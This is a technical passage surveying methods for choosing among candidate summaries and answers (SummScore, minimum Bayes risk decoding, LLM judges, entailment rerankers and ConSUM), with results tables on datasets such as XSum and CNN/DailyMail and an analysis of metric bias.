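Ravaut and colleagues tested SummScore on CNN/DailyMail, XSum, WikiHow's instruction articles and SAMSum's chat conversations. They generated summaries with PEGASUS, before any training on human-written summaries, using beam search, and with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), using nucleus sampling. Both models are far behind current ones. The table compares SummScore's choice from 20 candidates with PEGASUS's top beam or ChatGPT's first sample. The ROUGE-1 columns give the scores before and after reranking, and the other columns give the change in mean ROUGE.

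| Dataset | PEGASUS, ROUGE-1 | Change | ChatGPT, ROUGE-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 35.47 → 36.92 | +5.2% | 40.79 → 42.05 | +4.2% |
| XSum | 18.77 → 19.62 | +5.2% | 30.48 → 27.97 | −10.3% |
| WikiHow | 25.49 → 26.40 | +4.4% | 29.61 → 30.38 | +2.7% |
| SAMSum | 26.64 → 28.22 | +7.3% | 40.82 → 42.73 | +6.9% |

On CNN/DailyMail with PEGASUS, a random beam averaged 34.89 on ROUGE-1 and the oracle candidate 42.62. SummScore scored 36.92, recovering 26% of that gap, compared with 8% for always taking the top beam. SimCLS, which learned from gold references, also recovered 26% of the corresponding gap for BART's candidates. But BART had already been trained on the dataset's summaries, so the two selectors did not face the same task.

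The 26% also depends on a good choice of pseudo-reference. The version that tuned its weights on the first three sentences recovered 26%, while the other four recovered between 8% and 13%. For each dataset, the table shows the version that did best against the gold references, and a developer without gold references could not have chosen it that way. For CNN/DailyMail, though, a developer who knew that news articles put the main points first could have guessed the best version.

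Some of SummScore's gain with ChatGPT on WikiHow is luck. The first of several random samples should be as good as any other on average, but here a randomly picked sample had a mean ROUGE 1.4% higher than the first. SummScore's gain over the random pick is 1.3%.

The method that produced the pool mattered as well. Ravaut and colleagues repeated the CNN/DailyMail experiment with two other ways of getting 20 candidates from PEGASUS, and their averages give these recoveries in mean ROUGE:

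| Pool | Random | SummScore | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 26.52 | 28.38 | 33.71 | 26% |
| Diverse beam search | 23.78 | 27.87 | 33.13 | 44% |
| Nucleus sampling | 24.02 | 27.11 | 31.36 | 42% |

SummScore closed much more of the gap in the pools from diverse beam search and sampling, probably because those pools contained more candidates that were easy to reject. But its choices from beam search scored highest, so a developer who compared the three set-ups by recovery alone would pick the wrong one.

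Most of SummScore's benefit came from a single feature, BERTScore against the source. Choosing by that feature alone gave a mean ROUGE of 28.19 on CNN/DailyMail, a recovery of 23%. Choosing by ROUGE-1 against the source gave 26.90, a recovery of 5% and slightly worse than the top beam. BERTScore also did better than ROUGE-1 in Bao and colleagues' results on SummEval when the source served as the reference.

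Word overlap with the source did better on the other kinds of text. On WikiHow, selecting by ROUGE-1 against the source scored 17.21, about the same as the full SummScore at 17.18. On SAMSum, selecting by BLEU against the source scored 19.94, about the same as SummScore at 19.92. Selecting by diversity alone lowered mean ROUGE on all four datasets.

Averaged over the datasets, PEGASUS's top beam had a mean ROUGE of 18.46. Choosing candidates by BERTScore, the best single feature, raised this to 19.29, and choosing by an equally weighted sum of all the features raised it to 19.18. SummScore, which tunes the weights, reached 19.48, about 0.3 points above equal weighting but only about 0.2 above BERTScore alone.

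Summaries chosen by SummScore can also serve as training data. Ravaut and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on such summaries for CNN/DailyMail, after paraphrasing a quarter of them to reduce copying. After three rounds of this and a final reranking, ROUGE-1 was 39.76.

### Which candidates SummScore chose

Average scores may not show whether a method follows a simple rule, such as always choosing the longest summary. Ravaut and colleagues checked for this by counting how often SummScore chose the oracle candidate, the worst candidate by ROUGE or the longest one. With 20 candidates, a random choice would match each of these about 5% of the time, or somewhat more often when candidates tie.

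| Dataset | Generator | Oracle | Worst | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS | 15.2% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| XSum | PEGASUS | 12.3% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| WikiHow | PEGASUS | 10.7% | 7.7% | 64.4% |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 18.4% | 7.2% | 51.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | ChatGPT | 9.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| XSum | ChatGPT | 1.8% | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| WikiHow | ChatGPT | 9.0% | 6.1% | 39.6% |
| SAMSum | ChatGPT | 12.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

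Even where SummScore raised ROUGE, it rarely picked the oracle candidate. Its gains came mostly from picking candidates somewhat better than average. On XSum with ChatGPT, it picked the worst candidate seven times as often as the best. A selector whose choices were unrelated to ROUGE would pick both equally often, so on this dataset, candidates more like the source tended to be less like the gold summary.

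SummScore picked the longest candidate more often than chance in every row, and for word-overlap features the arithmetic explains why. With *m* words in common, ROUGE-1 *F*₁ against the source is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{\text{length of candidate} + \text{length of source}}$$

Copying one more word from the source adds 1 to both *m* and the denominator, and since *m* is smaller than the denominator, the score always rises. A WikiHow article averages 588 words and its gold summary 62, so copying more words can keep raising a candidate's score long after the candidate is longer than the gold summary. On that dataset with PEGASUS, the tuning put 87.5% of the total weight on ROUGE-1 against the source and only 2.5% on diversity. The length feature, which could have counteracted the preference for long candidates, got no weight.

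An XSum article about talks to form an Irish government shows the effect on a single choice. The oracle candidate from PEGASUS was one sentence saying that Micheál Martin's party would facilitate a minority government but not support a programme for government. SummScore ranked it tenth. The candidate it ranked first began with the same sentence, added another about water charges, and broke off partway through a third. The extra text lowered mean ROUGE against the gold summary from 21.25 to 19.28. According to the gold summary, negotiators from the two largest parties were about to meet for a final effort. The article as XSum presents it does not mention that meeting, so no selector could have learned of it from the source.

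### Why SummScore failed on XSum

The missing information results from how XSum was made. BBC articles open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) describes using that sentence as the gold summary and the rest of the article as the source document. Any information that appears only in the introduction is therefore missing from the source document.

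*What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019) includes an example in full. In the gold summary, a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining document starts with the location of "the incident", refers to the aircraft as a plane and doesn't contain the word "Portugal". Its first sentence shares only "on", "beach" and "in" with the gold summary, which gives it a ROUGE-1 of 16.

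That is a typical score for XSum. Narayan and colleagues measured how many words and word pairs in the gold summaries do not occur in the source. They also scored two kinds of extract against the gold summaries, the document's opening sentences and its highest-scoring sentences. Only someone with the gold summary could pick out the second kind. For XSum, each extract is a single sentence.

| Dataset | New words | New word pairs | ROUGE-1, opening | ROUGE-1, best extract |
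|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 17% | 54% | 29.15 | 50.38 |
| DailyMail | 17% | 54% | 40.68 | 55.12 |
| XSum | 36% | 83% | 16.30 | 29.79 |

On the CNN and DailyMail articles, a summary made of well-chosen source sentences scores above 50. ChatGPT averaged 40.79 before reranking, so a candidate that stays closer to the right sentences can score much higher. On XSum, ChatGPT's first sample scored 30.48, slightly above the best sentence in the document. Any candidate with that score must get part of it from rewording and condensing, and SummScore rates candidates lower the more they do either.

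PEGASUS started from 18.77 on XSum, far below the best extract. Its summaries were almost entirely copied, with less than 1% new word pairs. SummScore therefore only had to pick out the sentences worth copying, and similarity to the rest of the document is a reasonable guide to that. Ravaut and colleagues similarly suggest that the pseudo-references from XSum documents differ too much from the gold summaries, and that PEGASUS avoided this problem because its scores were so much lower than ChatGPT's.

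Their experiments with other generators mostly support this. They fine-tuned models on one dataset, had them summarise another, and reranked the results with SummScore. Over 30 such combinations, mean ROUGE rose by 7.5% on average, but by only 1.3% when the test articles came from XSum. Three of the generators tested on XSum had a ROUGE-1 of 23.9 or more before reranking, and SummScore lowered mean ROUGE for all three, by between 0.05% and 1.5%. BART models trained on SAMSum and WikiHow started at 20.8 and 23.8, and their mean ROUGE rose by 2.0% and 6.4%. The starting score does not decide the outcome by itself, since the model that started at 23.8 improved while one that started at 23.9 got worse.

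SAMSum complicates the copying part of the explanation. Ravaut and colleagues found that 34% of the words in its gold summaries are new, the same as in XSum, as are 79% of the word pairs, compared with 83% in XSum. ChatGPT also already scored high on SAMSum, yet SummScore raised its mean ROUGE by 6.9%. One therefore cannot predict from a dataset's share of new words whether the method will work.

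One likely reason for the difference is that SAMSum's summarisers described complete conversations, so the source contains the events in the gold summary, even if the wording differs. The tuning also weighted the features differently for the two datasets. For ChatGPT's summaries of SAMSum conversations, it gave the word-overlap features no weight and put most of the weight on BLEURT and BARTScore. For XSum, it gave word overlap a quarter of the weight and most of the rest to BERTScore.

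Length probably also contributed to the fall in ROUGE on XSum. The gold summaries average 23 words, and SummScore chose the ChatGPT candidate closest to that length only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Each extra word that is not in the gold summary lowers ROUGE's precision. But word matching and length may not explain the whole fall, because BERTScore against the gold summaries also dropped, from 88.78 to 88.05.

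### What readers preferred

A fall in ROUGE on XSum means that SummScore's choices were less like the BBC's introductions. Readers might still have found them just as useful, but the human test of SummScore covered only CNN/DailyMail, with PEGASUS as the generator. Ravaut and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 articles, each with the top beam and SummScore's choice, and asked which summary was more informative and which was more factually consistent. They then repeated the test with a PEGASUS model trained on XSum. The table gives the average number of articles, out of 50, for each answer.

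| Generator and question | SummScore | Top beam | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, informative | 20.7 | 11.3 | 18.0 |
| PEGASUS, consistent | 19.3 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| PEGASUS trained on XSum, informative | 24.0 | 5.7 | 20.3 |
| PEGASUS trained on XSum, consistent | 18.7 | 4.7 | 26.7 |

The students chose SummScore's summary more often on both questions. The lead was largest for the model trained on XSum. That model had learned to write single sentences, while CNN/DailyMail's gold summaries average 55 words, so SummScore's tendency to pick longer candidates would have helped. For the original PEGASUS, SummScore led on consistency by fewer than five articles, about as much as the students differed from one another. They also disagreed about when to call a tie, and in seven of the 50 pairs the two summaries were identical.

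Automatic consistency checks gave mixed results. QAFactEval, which combines question answering with entailment, scored SummScore's choices slightly above the top beam on all four datasets. FactCC, a classifier that flags sentences the source does not support, scored them above the top beam on the two news datasets but below it on WikiHow and SAMSum.

The human test of SummaReranker had a similar design. Three raters judged 50 summaries from each of three datasets, and they more often found the reranked summary more faithful. In both tests, raters compared the reranked summary with the one the generator would have returned without reranking. In neither test did they compare a candidate chosen for its likeness to the source with the candidate from the same pool that had the highest ROUGE score against the gold summary.

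## Experiments that use the other samples as references

SummScore selects the candidate most similar to the source document, whereas minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects the one most similar to the other samples.

### Finding the consensus candidate

Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, start from an ideal that no program can compute. The best candidate would be the one with the highest expected score against all the references that people might write:

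$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{people}}\,[u(y, r)]$$

Here *u* is the reference-based metric. MBR replaces the human references with the model's own samples. The program draws *N* samples, scores each one against each of the others, and returns the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The "risk" in the name is the expected error, which is lowest where the expected score is highest.

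Suppose that a model writes four more summaries of the bridge story:

- **D:** "Cracks close the old bridge for six weeks."
- **E:** "The old bridge is closed for six weeks."
- **F:** "The city closed the bridge for six weeks."
- **G:** "Traffic can cross the bridge in two weeks."

Each has eight words, so the ROUGE-1 score for any pair is the number of words they share, divided by eight.

| Candidate | vs D | vs E | vs F | vs G | Average |
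|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| F | 0.63 | 0.75 | – | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| G | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | – | 0.38 |

E ranks first. G, the only summary with the wrong duration, ranks last because it differs from the others, and the program never checks the source. Swapping "six" and "two" in all four summaries would leave every score unchanged, and the program would return a summary with the wrong duration. The program can also favor summaries that omit information. D is the only summary that gives the reason for the closure, and the word "cracks" counts against it because no other sample contains it.

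Consensus therefore cannot detect an error or omission that most samples share. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the pool, such as a stronger model's answer or a check against the source. ConSUM, the method in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), adds such a source check to MBR.

The metric determines what counts as agreement. If *u* is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, MBR returns the most frequent sample. If *u* compares only the final answers to a maths problem, MBR amounts to a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods with other names are versions of MBR. In *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2022), Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky applied MBR to summarisation, translation and other tasks under the name "crowd sampling".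 They drew all the samples from one model and used a neural metric to compare them. According to Bertsch and colleagues, Suzgun and colleagues regarded the samples as a weak stand-in for what people would write.

### One judge, with and without references

Comparing MBR with reference-free selection is difficult if the two use different metrics, because one metric may be better. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, avoided this problem by using the same LLM judge, Prometheus-2-7B, for both. The judge takes an instruction, a grading scale, a candidate answer and, optionally, a reference answer, and it outputs a written assessment and a score from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues ran it without references for best-of-N, and with the other samples as references for MBR.

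Five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each generated 30 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.3. The prompts came from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and its score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins against GPT-4's answers, adjusted for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. GPT-4o graded both. The table gives the average gain over greedy decoding.

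| Selector | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, judge without references | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with the judge | +3.62 | +0.28 |

Using the other samples as references doubled the judge's gain. MBR with ROUGE-1, which doesn't use the instruction, did almost as well as the judge without references. Agreement among samples is therefore informative even when measured crudely.

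The result also holds for other judges. On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues compared the two methods with six judges and the same five Llama models, and MBR scored higher in all 30 combinations. The difference was largest with Llama-3-70B as the judge, which raised the average score by 0.06 without references and 0.41 with them.

For a pool of 30 answers, MBR needs 870 judge calls (30 × 29), while best-of-N needs 30. Best-of-N would probably not have caught up with more samples, since both methods stopped improving at about 20 candidates when Wu and colleagues varied the number for Llama-2-70B. An alternative that needs less computation than MBR is to put all 30 answers into one prompt and ask the model which is the most consistent with the rest. For two Llama-3.1 models, this raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.35 points on average, compared with 4.85 for MBR.

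Another way to avoid the extra computation is to train the generator on the judge's choices. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to favour the highest-scoring of 12 samples over the lowest-scoring one. After three rounds, its greedy answers scored 6.75 on MT-Bench's opening questions, up from 5.85. Training on best-of-N choices instead raised the score to 6.56. Applying MBR to the original model's samples gave 6.31, so the trained model did better without selecting among samples.

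GPT-4o assigned all these grades, and it might have the same biases as the judges because it is also a language model. Wu and colleagues report that a human study supported GPT-4o's verdicts. They also compared the judges' MBR scores with GPT-4o's scores for the same Llama-3-8B answers, and found average rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.14. They conclude that the judges are unlikely to be strongly biased towards GPT-4o's preferences. But if the scores are jointly normal, such low correlations also mean a recovery of at most 14%.

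The advantage may also be smaller for summaries, because the judge can be given the source document to check them against. Many AlpacaEval prompts are requests for facts or advice, and a judge without a reference can check the answer only against its own knowledge.

### Why the references helped

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that LLM judges are more accurate with a reference, as several earlier studies found. But those studies used reference answers that people had written or checked, whereas Wu and colleagues used another sample from the same model, which was on average no better than the candidate. In the prompt for the Llama-3 judges, they nevertheless described this sample as the best possible answer from a human expert and stated that a good answer should share its content and style.

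The other explanation is that averaging cancels some of the judge's mistakes. A candidate's MBR score averages 29 judgments, while its best-of-N score is a single judgment. Averaging also breaks ties. Prometheus can give only five different scores, so many of the 30 candidates will tie for first place in best-of-N, but an average of 29 scores can take 117 values.

Wu and colleagues did not separate these effects. One test would be to run the judge 29 times per candidate without a reference and average the results. Their experiment with Starling-RM-7B, a reference-free model that gives continuous scores, suggests that references are not essential. Best-of-N with Starling raised MT-Bench scores by 0.34, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues suggest that Starling's finer scale may be one reason, but also note that Starling may suit chat questions better.

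Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, show exactly how much averaging can help. Let *q* be the quality that a person would assign to a candidate, *u*ⱼ its score against reference *j*, and *ū* the average of those scores over *M* references. Then

$$(q - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(q - u_j)^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(u_j - \bar{u})^2$$

The left side, the squared error of the average score, equals the mean squared error of the individual scores minus their spread. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and two references give scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Each score is off by 0.2, but their average is exactly right. If both references give 0.5, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. Averaging also doesn't help when the samples share a mistake and all give the same inflated score to a candidate that repeats it.

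Accurate individual scores limit the spread, because scores that are all close to *q* must also be close to one another. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that the benefit of averaging disappears as the individual errors approach zero.

Data from translation allow a more direct comparison of reference types. MetricX scores a translation against a reference, and MetricX-QE scores it from the source alone. Kovacs and colleagues measured how well each tracked their raters' error scores. Averaged over the six language pairs, the rank correlations were:

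| Metric | Reference | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | none | 0.132 |
| MetricX | one human translation | 0.138 |
| MetricX | 128 samples | 0.158 |

All ten reference-based metrics in the comparison had a higher average correlation when they used the samples as references than when they used the human translation. However, the human translations were weak references, since the raters preferred greedy output to them in every language pair. Most of the rated translations were also ones that a metric had already chosen, so the correlations could differ for a complete pool.

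### Bias towards the metric that chooses

Bertsch and colleagues write that, given enough samples, MBR outscores beam search and single samples in almost every setting. They also warn that it generally raises the score on the metric used to choose more than on any other, and that it inherits that metric's faults. For example, MBR with BLEU favours short sentences. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich found that MBR with COMET, a trained translation metric, produced more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them.

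Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the effect on English–German translation, using 256 candidates from a small model as references for one another. For each metric, the table compares sampled output without MBR, the candidate that MBR chose with that metric, and the oracle candidate. All scores are against the human reference.

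| Metric | Without MBR | MBR | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.2 | 24.1 | 41.9 | 5% |
| chrF | 50.4 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 13% |
| BERTScore | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 27% |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 61.1 | 67.7 | 53% |
| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 75% |

The samples were a good substitute for the human reference with COMET and a very poor one with BLEU. COMET uses the source as well as the reference, so its scores probably depend less on how the reference is worded. BLEU and chrF count shared words and character strings, respectively, and a model's samples are a poor guide to a particular translator's wording.

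Closing 75% of the gap in COMET does not mean the translations improved by that much. Choosing by COMET lowered BLEU by 0.5 points, and choosing by BLEURT lowered it by 1.4. Choosing by BLEU slightly lowered both COMET and BLEURT. Soetedjo and colleagues report the same kind of overfitting for summaries on XSum.

Kovacs and colleagues found a similar division among metrics. MBR with MetricX improved the scores from most other neural metrics but cut BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1. The human ratings help explain why choosing by a single metric generally brought no overall gain. Doing so tended to make translations into or from widely used languages more fluent, but it made translations less accurate for most language pairs.

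In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out that afternoon. MBR with MetricX and MBR with XCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater marked this as a serious error. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that fluent mistakes like this are chosen when many samples contain them, because MetricX compares the candidate with the samples and does not use the source.

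Two other metrics, COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL, scored the same translation below the greedy one. Choosing by average rank across several metrics gave a clumsy but accurate translation instead. The combination that raters liked best overall included neural and word-overlap metrics, some reference-based and some reference-free. A version that needs less compute uses reference-free metrics to reduce the pool to 32 candidates and then applies MBR.

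Soetedjo and colleagues try to reduce the bias without adding a second metric. They arrange the pairwise scores in a grid, as in the bridge example, and use singular value decomposition to separate the grid into patterns of decreasing strength. They keep only the strongest one to three patterns, assuming the weaker ones are mostly noise, and average the scores as usual. With BLEURT as the selecting metric, keeping one pattern lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1 and raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3, which was still below the 23.2 for output without MBR. The method did not help when BLEU was the selecting metric.

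A metric such as BLEU can give a different score when the candidate and the reference are swapped. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) computes the score in both directions and varies the weight of each. In translation, giving the reversed comparison more weight generally helped MBR with BERTScore and hurt it with BLEU and chrF.

### Which samples make good references

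Using more samples as references improves the choice of output, but the gains shrink as references are added. Kamigaito and colleagues generated 64 candidate summaries per document with BART models and chose among them by BERTScore, using between 4 and 64 further samples as references. The table gives the BERTScore of the chosen summaries against the gold references.

| Dataset | 4 references | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
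|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 28.6 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| XSum | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 16 references. Using 16 instead of 64 also cuts the number of comparisons by three-quarters. The experiment used BERTScore both to choose and to grade the summaries, so the figures are weak evidence of how readers would have rated them.

How much variety the pool needs is less clear. When Wu and colleagues raised the temperature for Llama-2-70B, MBR improved at first, then got much worse above 1.0 as the individual answers deteriorated. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, got variety by using differently worded prompts. In their sentence simplification tests, no single prompt was best for every input, and a prompt that did badly on average sometimes produced the best candidate.

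Heineman and colleagues found that, at low temperatures, using several prompts gave more varied candidates and better final choices. Their strongest evidence comes from programming, where tests determine the score, so metric bias cannot inflate it. With 20 candidates per task, using several prompts instead of one raised the share of problems that CodeLlama-70B solved from 61.6% to 68.9%. GPT-4 improved less, from 81.7% to 82.9%.

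Candidates and references can come from different sets of samples. Bertsch and colleagues recommend using good outputs as candidates and references that represent the full range of what the model might write. Ohashi and colleagues tested this on translation by keeping the candidates fixed and changing only how they sampled the references. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 gave the best references in all four language directions, although another method had produced the best candidates. Beam search gave the worst references, but MBR with those references still outscored ordinary beam search output on COMET22, the metric MBR had used to choose its outputs.

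Ohashi and colleagues then looked for a property of the references that would predict these differences. Earlier researchers had suggested that good references are both varied and probable, but a measure of this correlated only weakly with the results, and in the wrong direction. A better predictor was how unusual the human translation was among the samples. MBR did better when the translation was close to a good number of them, even if it was far from others. For one such measure, the rank correlations with performance ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, although each was calculated from only six sets of references.

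## Experiments that choose for factual consistency

A summary can agree with other samples or resemble the source and still be incorrect. Several research groups have therefore chosen candidate summaries by whether the source supports their claims. These selection methods raised source-consistency scores much more than ROUGE scores.

### Reranking with entailment models

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) were the first to rerank summaries with entailment models. They began by measuring how often summaries were wrong, having nine crowdworkers judge each summary sentence against the article. They counted a summary as incorrect if any sentence was.

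Among three systems tested on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, the one with the lowest ROUGE-1 (39.49) made errors in 8% of its summaries. The other two scored 40.88 and 41.52 and made errors in 26% and 25% of theirs, respectively. They also reworded the source more, which gave them more chances to make errors. In one incorrect summary, Prince George, rather than his mother, was due to give birth.

To rerank the candidates, Falke and colleagues compared every sentence *s* of a summary with every sentence *d* of the source document *D*:

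$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} p_{\text{ent}}(d, s_j)$$

Here *p*ₑₙₜ(*d*, *s*) is the model's probability that *d* entails *s*. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting sentence is enough, and averages over the *n* summary sentences because all of them need support.

The experiment used 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. A random choice was incorrect 50.7% of the time, and the summariser's own first choice 42.1%. Reranking with BERT lowered the error rate to 28.0%. A perfect selector would have made no errors, so BERT closed 45% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Two of the four other entailment models did worse than the summariser's own ranking.

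Reranking did not help on new articles. BERT was not available for this test, so Falke and colleagues used a weaker model, ESIM, to choose among 100 candidates per article. The number of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 out of 100. ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. This difference could easily be chance, but a larger pool of candidates is also more likely to contain an incorrect summary that scores highly.

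One article in the first experiment reported that the house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, opened for inspection a day after his death. A summary sentence stated that the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence at least a 96% probability of being entailed by the article, probably because nearly all its words appear there.

### Learning to imitate a consistency metric

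In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (Pernes, Mendes and Martins, 2022), the reranker is a BERT model that learns to reproduce another metric's rankings. The other metric can use gold references during training, but the reranker needs only the document and the candidate. It gives each candidate *y* an "energy" *E*, with lower values for better summaries, and converts the energies into a probability of being the best in the pool:

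$$P(y_i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{-E(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(y_j)}}$$

Training ranks the candidates by the target metric. It then maximises the probability of picking the best one first, the second-best from those that remain, and so on.

For their human test, Pernes and colleagues used a target that adds two scores from a family of metrics called CTC. The consistency score is the average confidence that the source supports each token of the summary. The relevance score multiplies the consistency score by the average confidence that the summary covers each token of the gold reference. The table shows results on CNN/DailyMail with eight candidates from BART.

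| Selector | ROUGE-1 | CTC consistency | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's top beam | 43.64 | 95.01 | 55.68 |
| Reranker trained on ROUGE-L | 44.90 | 95.01 | 54.95 |
| Reranker trained on consistency + relevance | 43.88 | 96.15 | 61.67 |
| CTC consistency used directly | 43.43 | 96.69 | 61.36 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 by 1.26 points without improving consistency. Training on the two CTC scores raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.24 points but raised FactCC by six, even though FactCC was not part of the target. Choosing outputs directly by CTC consistency slightly lowered ROUGE-1 here but raised it on XSum, from 42.67 to 43.02.

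Pernes and colleagues also scored BRIO, which learns to rank summaries by ROUGE. It had the highest ROUGE-1 score in their comparison (47.97), but its FactCC score was 33.05, far below that of ordinary BART.

Two specialists in linguistics then compared summaries of 30 articles from each dataset. The table shows how often they preferred the summary chosen by the reranker trained on consistency and relevance, and how often they preferred BART's top beam. The remaining comparisons were ties.

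| Criterion | CNN/DailyMail, reranked | CNN/DailyMail, top beam | XSum, reranked | XSum, top beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 13% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Relevance | 30% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Fluency | 24% | 18% | 30% | 7% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the reranked summaries did better on all three criteria, although 80% of the consistency comparisons were ties. On XSum, only fluency clearly improved, and the reranker had not been trained to improve it.

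The specialists also compared the reranked summaries with those of CLIFF, a summariser trained to distinguish consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. On XSum, they preferred CLIFF's summary for consistency in 27% of comparisons and the reranked summary in 10%. The reranked summary had the higher CTC consistency score for 22 of the same 30 articles.

An example from XSum shows how the metric can fail. Portugal had offered citizenship to descendants of Jews who were forced to leave the country. BART's top beam reported this correctly and had a CTC consistency score of 86.8. The reranker chose a summary that scored 93.1 but wrongly described them as descendants of Jews who "fled to Portugal".

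*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes another way to rerank beam-search candidates, by combining several faithfulness metrics.

### How ConSUM checks facts

In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo and colleagues present ConSUM, which combines a check against the source with agreement among samples. The check uses either FENICE or FIZZ, metrics that split a summary into short factual statements and test each one with an entailment model.

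FENICE comes from *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024). A language model extracts the summary's claims, and each claim *c* gets the score of the source passage *s* that supports it best. FIZZ, from *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), extracts smaller statements, or atomic facts, *a*. It discards any that the summary itself does not entail, since the language model sometimes adds irrelevant ones such as "The mass is a noun". In simplified form, the two scores are:

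$$\text{FENICE} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\max_{s}\bigl[p_{\text{ent}}(s,c) - p_{\text{con}}(s,c)\bigr]$$

$$\text{FIZZ} = \min_{a}\,\max_{s}\, p_{\text{ent}}(s,a)$$

Here |*C*| is the number of claims and *p*꜀ₒₙ is the probability of contradiction. FENICE averages over claims, while FIZZ uses only the worst-supported fact. Suppose one summary has nine claims that each score 1 and a false claim that scores −1, and a second has three claims that each score 0.7. FENICE ranks the first higher, at 0.8 against 0.7. FIZZ would give the first almost 0 and rank the second higher.

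Both metrics replace pronouns with names before checking a statement, and both check it against longer passages when no single sentence supports it. Scirè and colleagues tested a simple version that, like the 2019 formula, compares whole summary sentences with single source sentences. It classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a balanced accuracy of 55.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Splitting sentences into claims added 2.9 points, resolving pronouns added 2.7, and using longer passages added the most, 10.1, bringing balanced accuracy to 71.6%.

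ConSUM uses a version of FENICE that has a smaller claim extractor and reached 68.9% on a benchmark where FIZZ reached 71.0%. Both metrics therefore make many mistakes, and neither penalises omissions.

For agreement, ConSUM applies MBR with MENLI, an entailment-based metric. Chen and Eger (2022) developed it in *MENLI* because similar texts can make incompatible claims. They give the example of "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" and "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine". In their translation tests, a metric had to choose between a correct paraphrase of the reference and a near-copy containing an error. ROUGE chose the paraphrase 34% of the time, BERTScore 65%, and the two entailment metrics 85% and 87%.

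ConSUM uses MENLI to compute the probability that the candidate entails each pseudo-reference, subtracts the probability that the candidate contradicts it, and averages the results. A candidate that contains more information can entail more of the content in the pseudo-references, which may explain why Soetedjo and colleagues found that MENLI scores rose slightly with length.

The final score is a weighted sum:

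$$\text{score} = w\,Z(\text{agreement}) + (1-w)\,Z(\text{source check})$$

*Z* puts both parts on the same scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean. The main experiments used 16 candidates, 64 pseudo-references and *w* = 0.75. Soetedjo and colleagues drew the pseudo-references by epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens with a probability below a fixed threshold (0.02 here).

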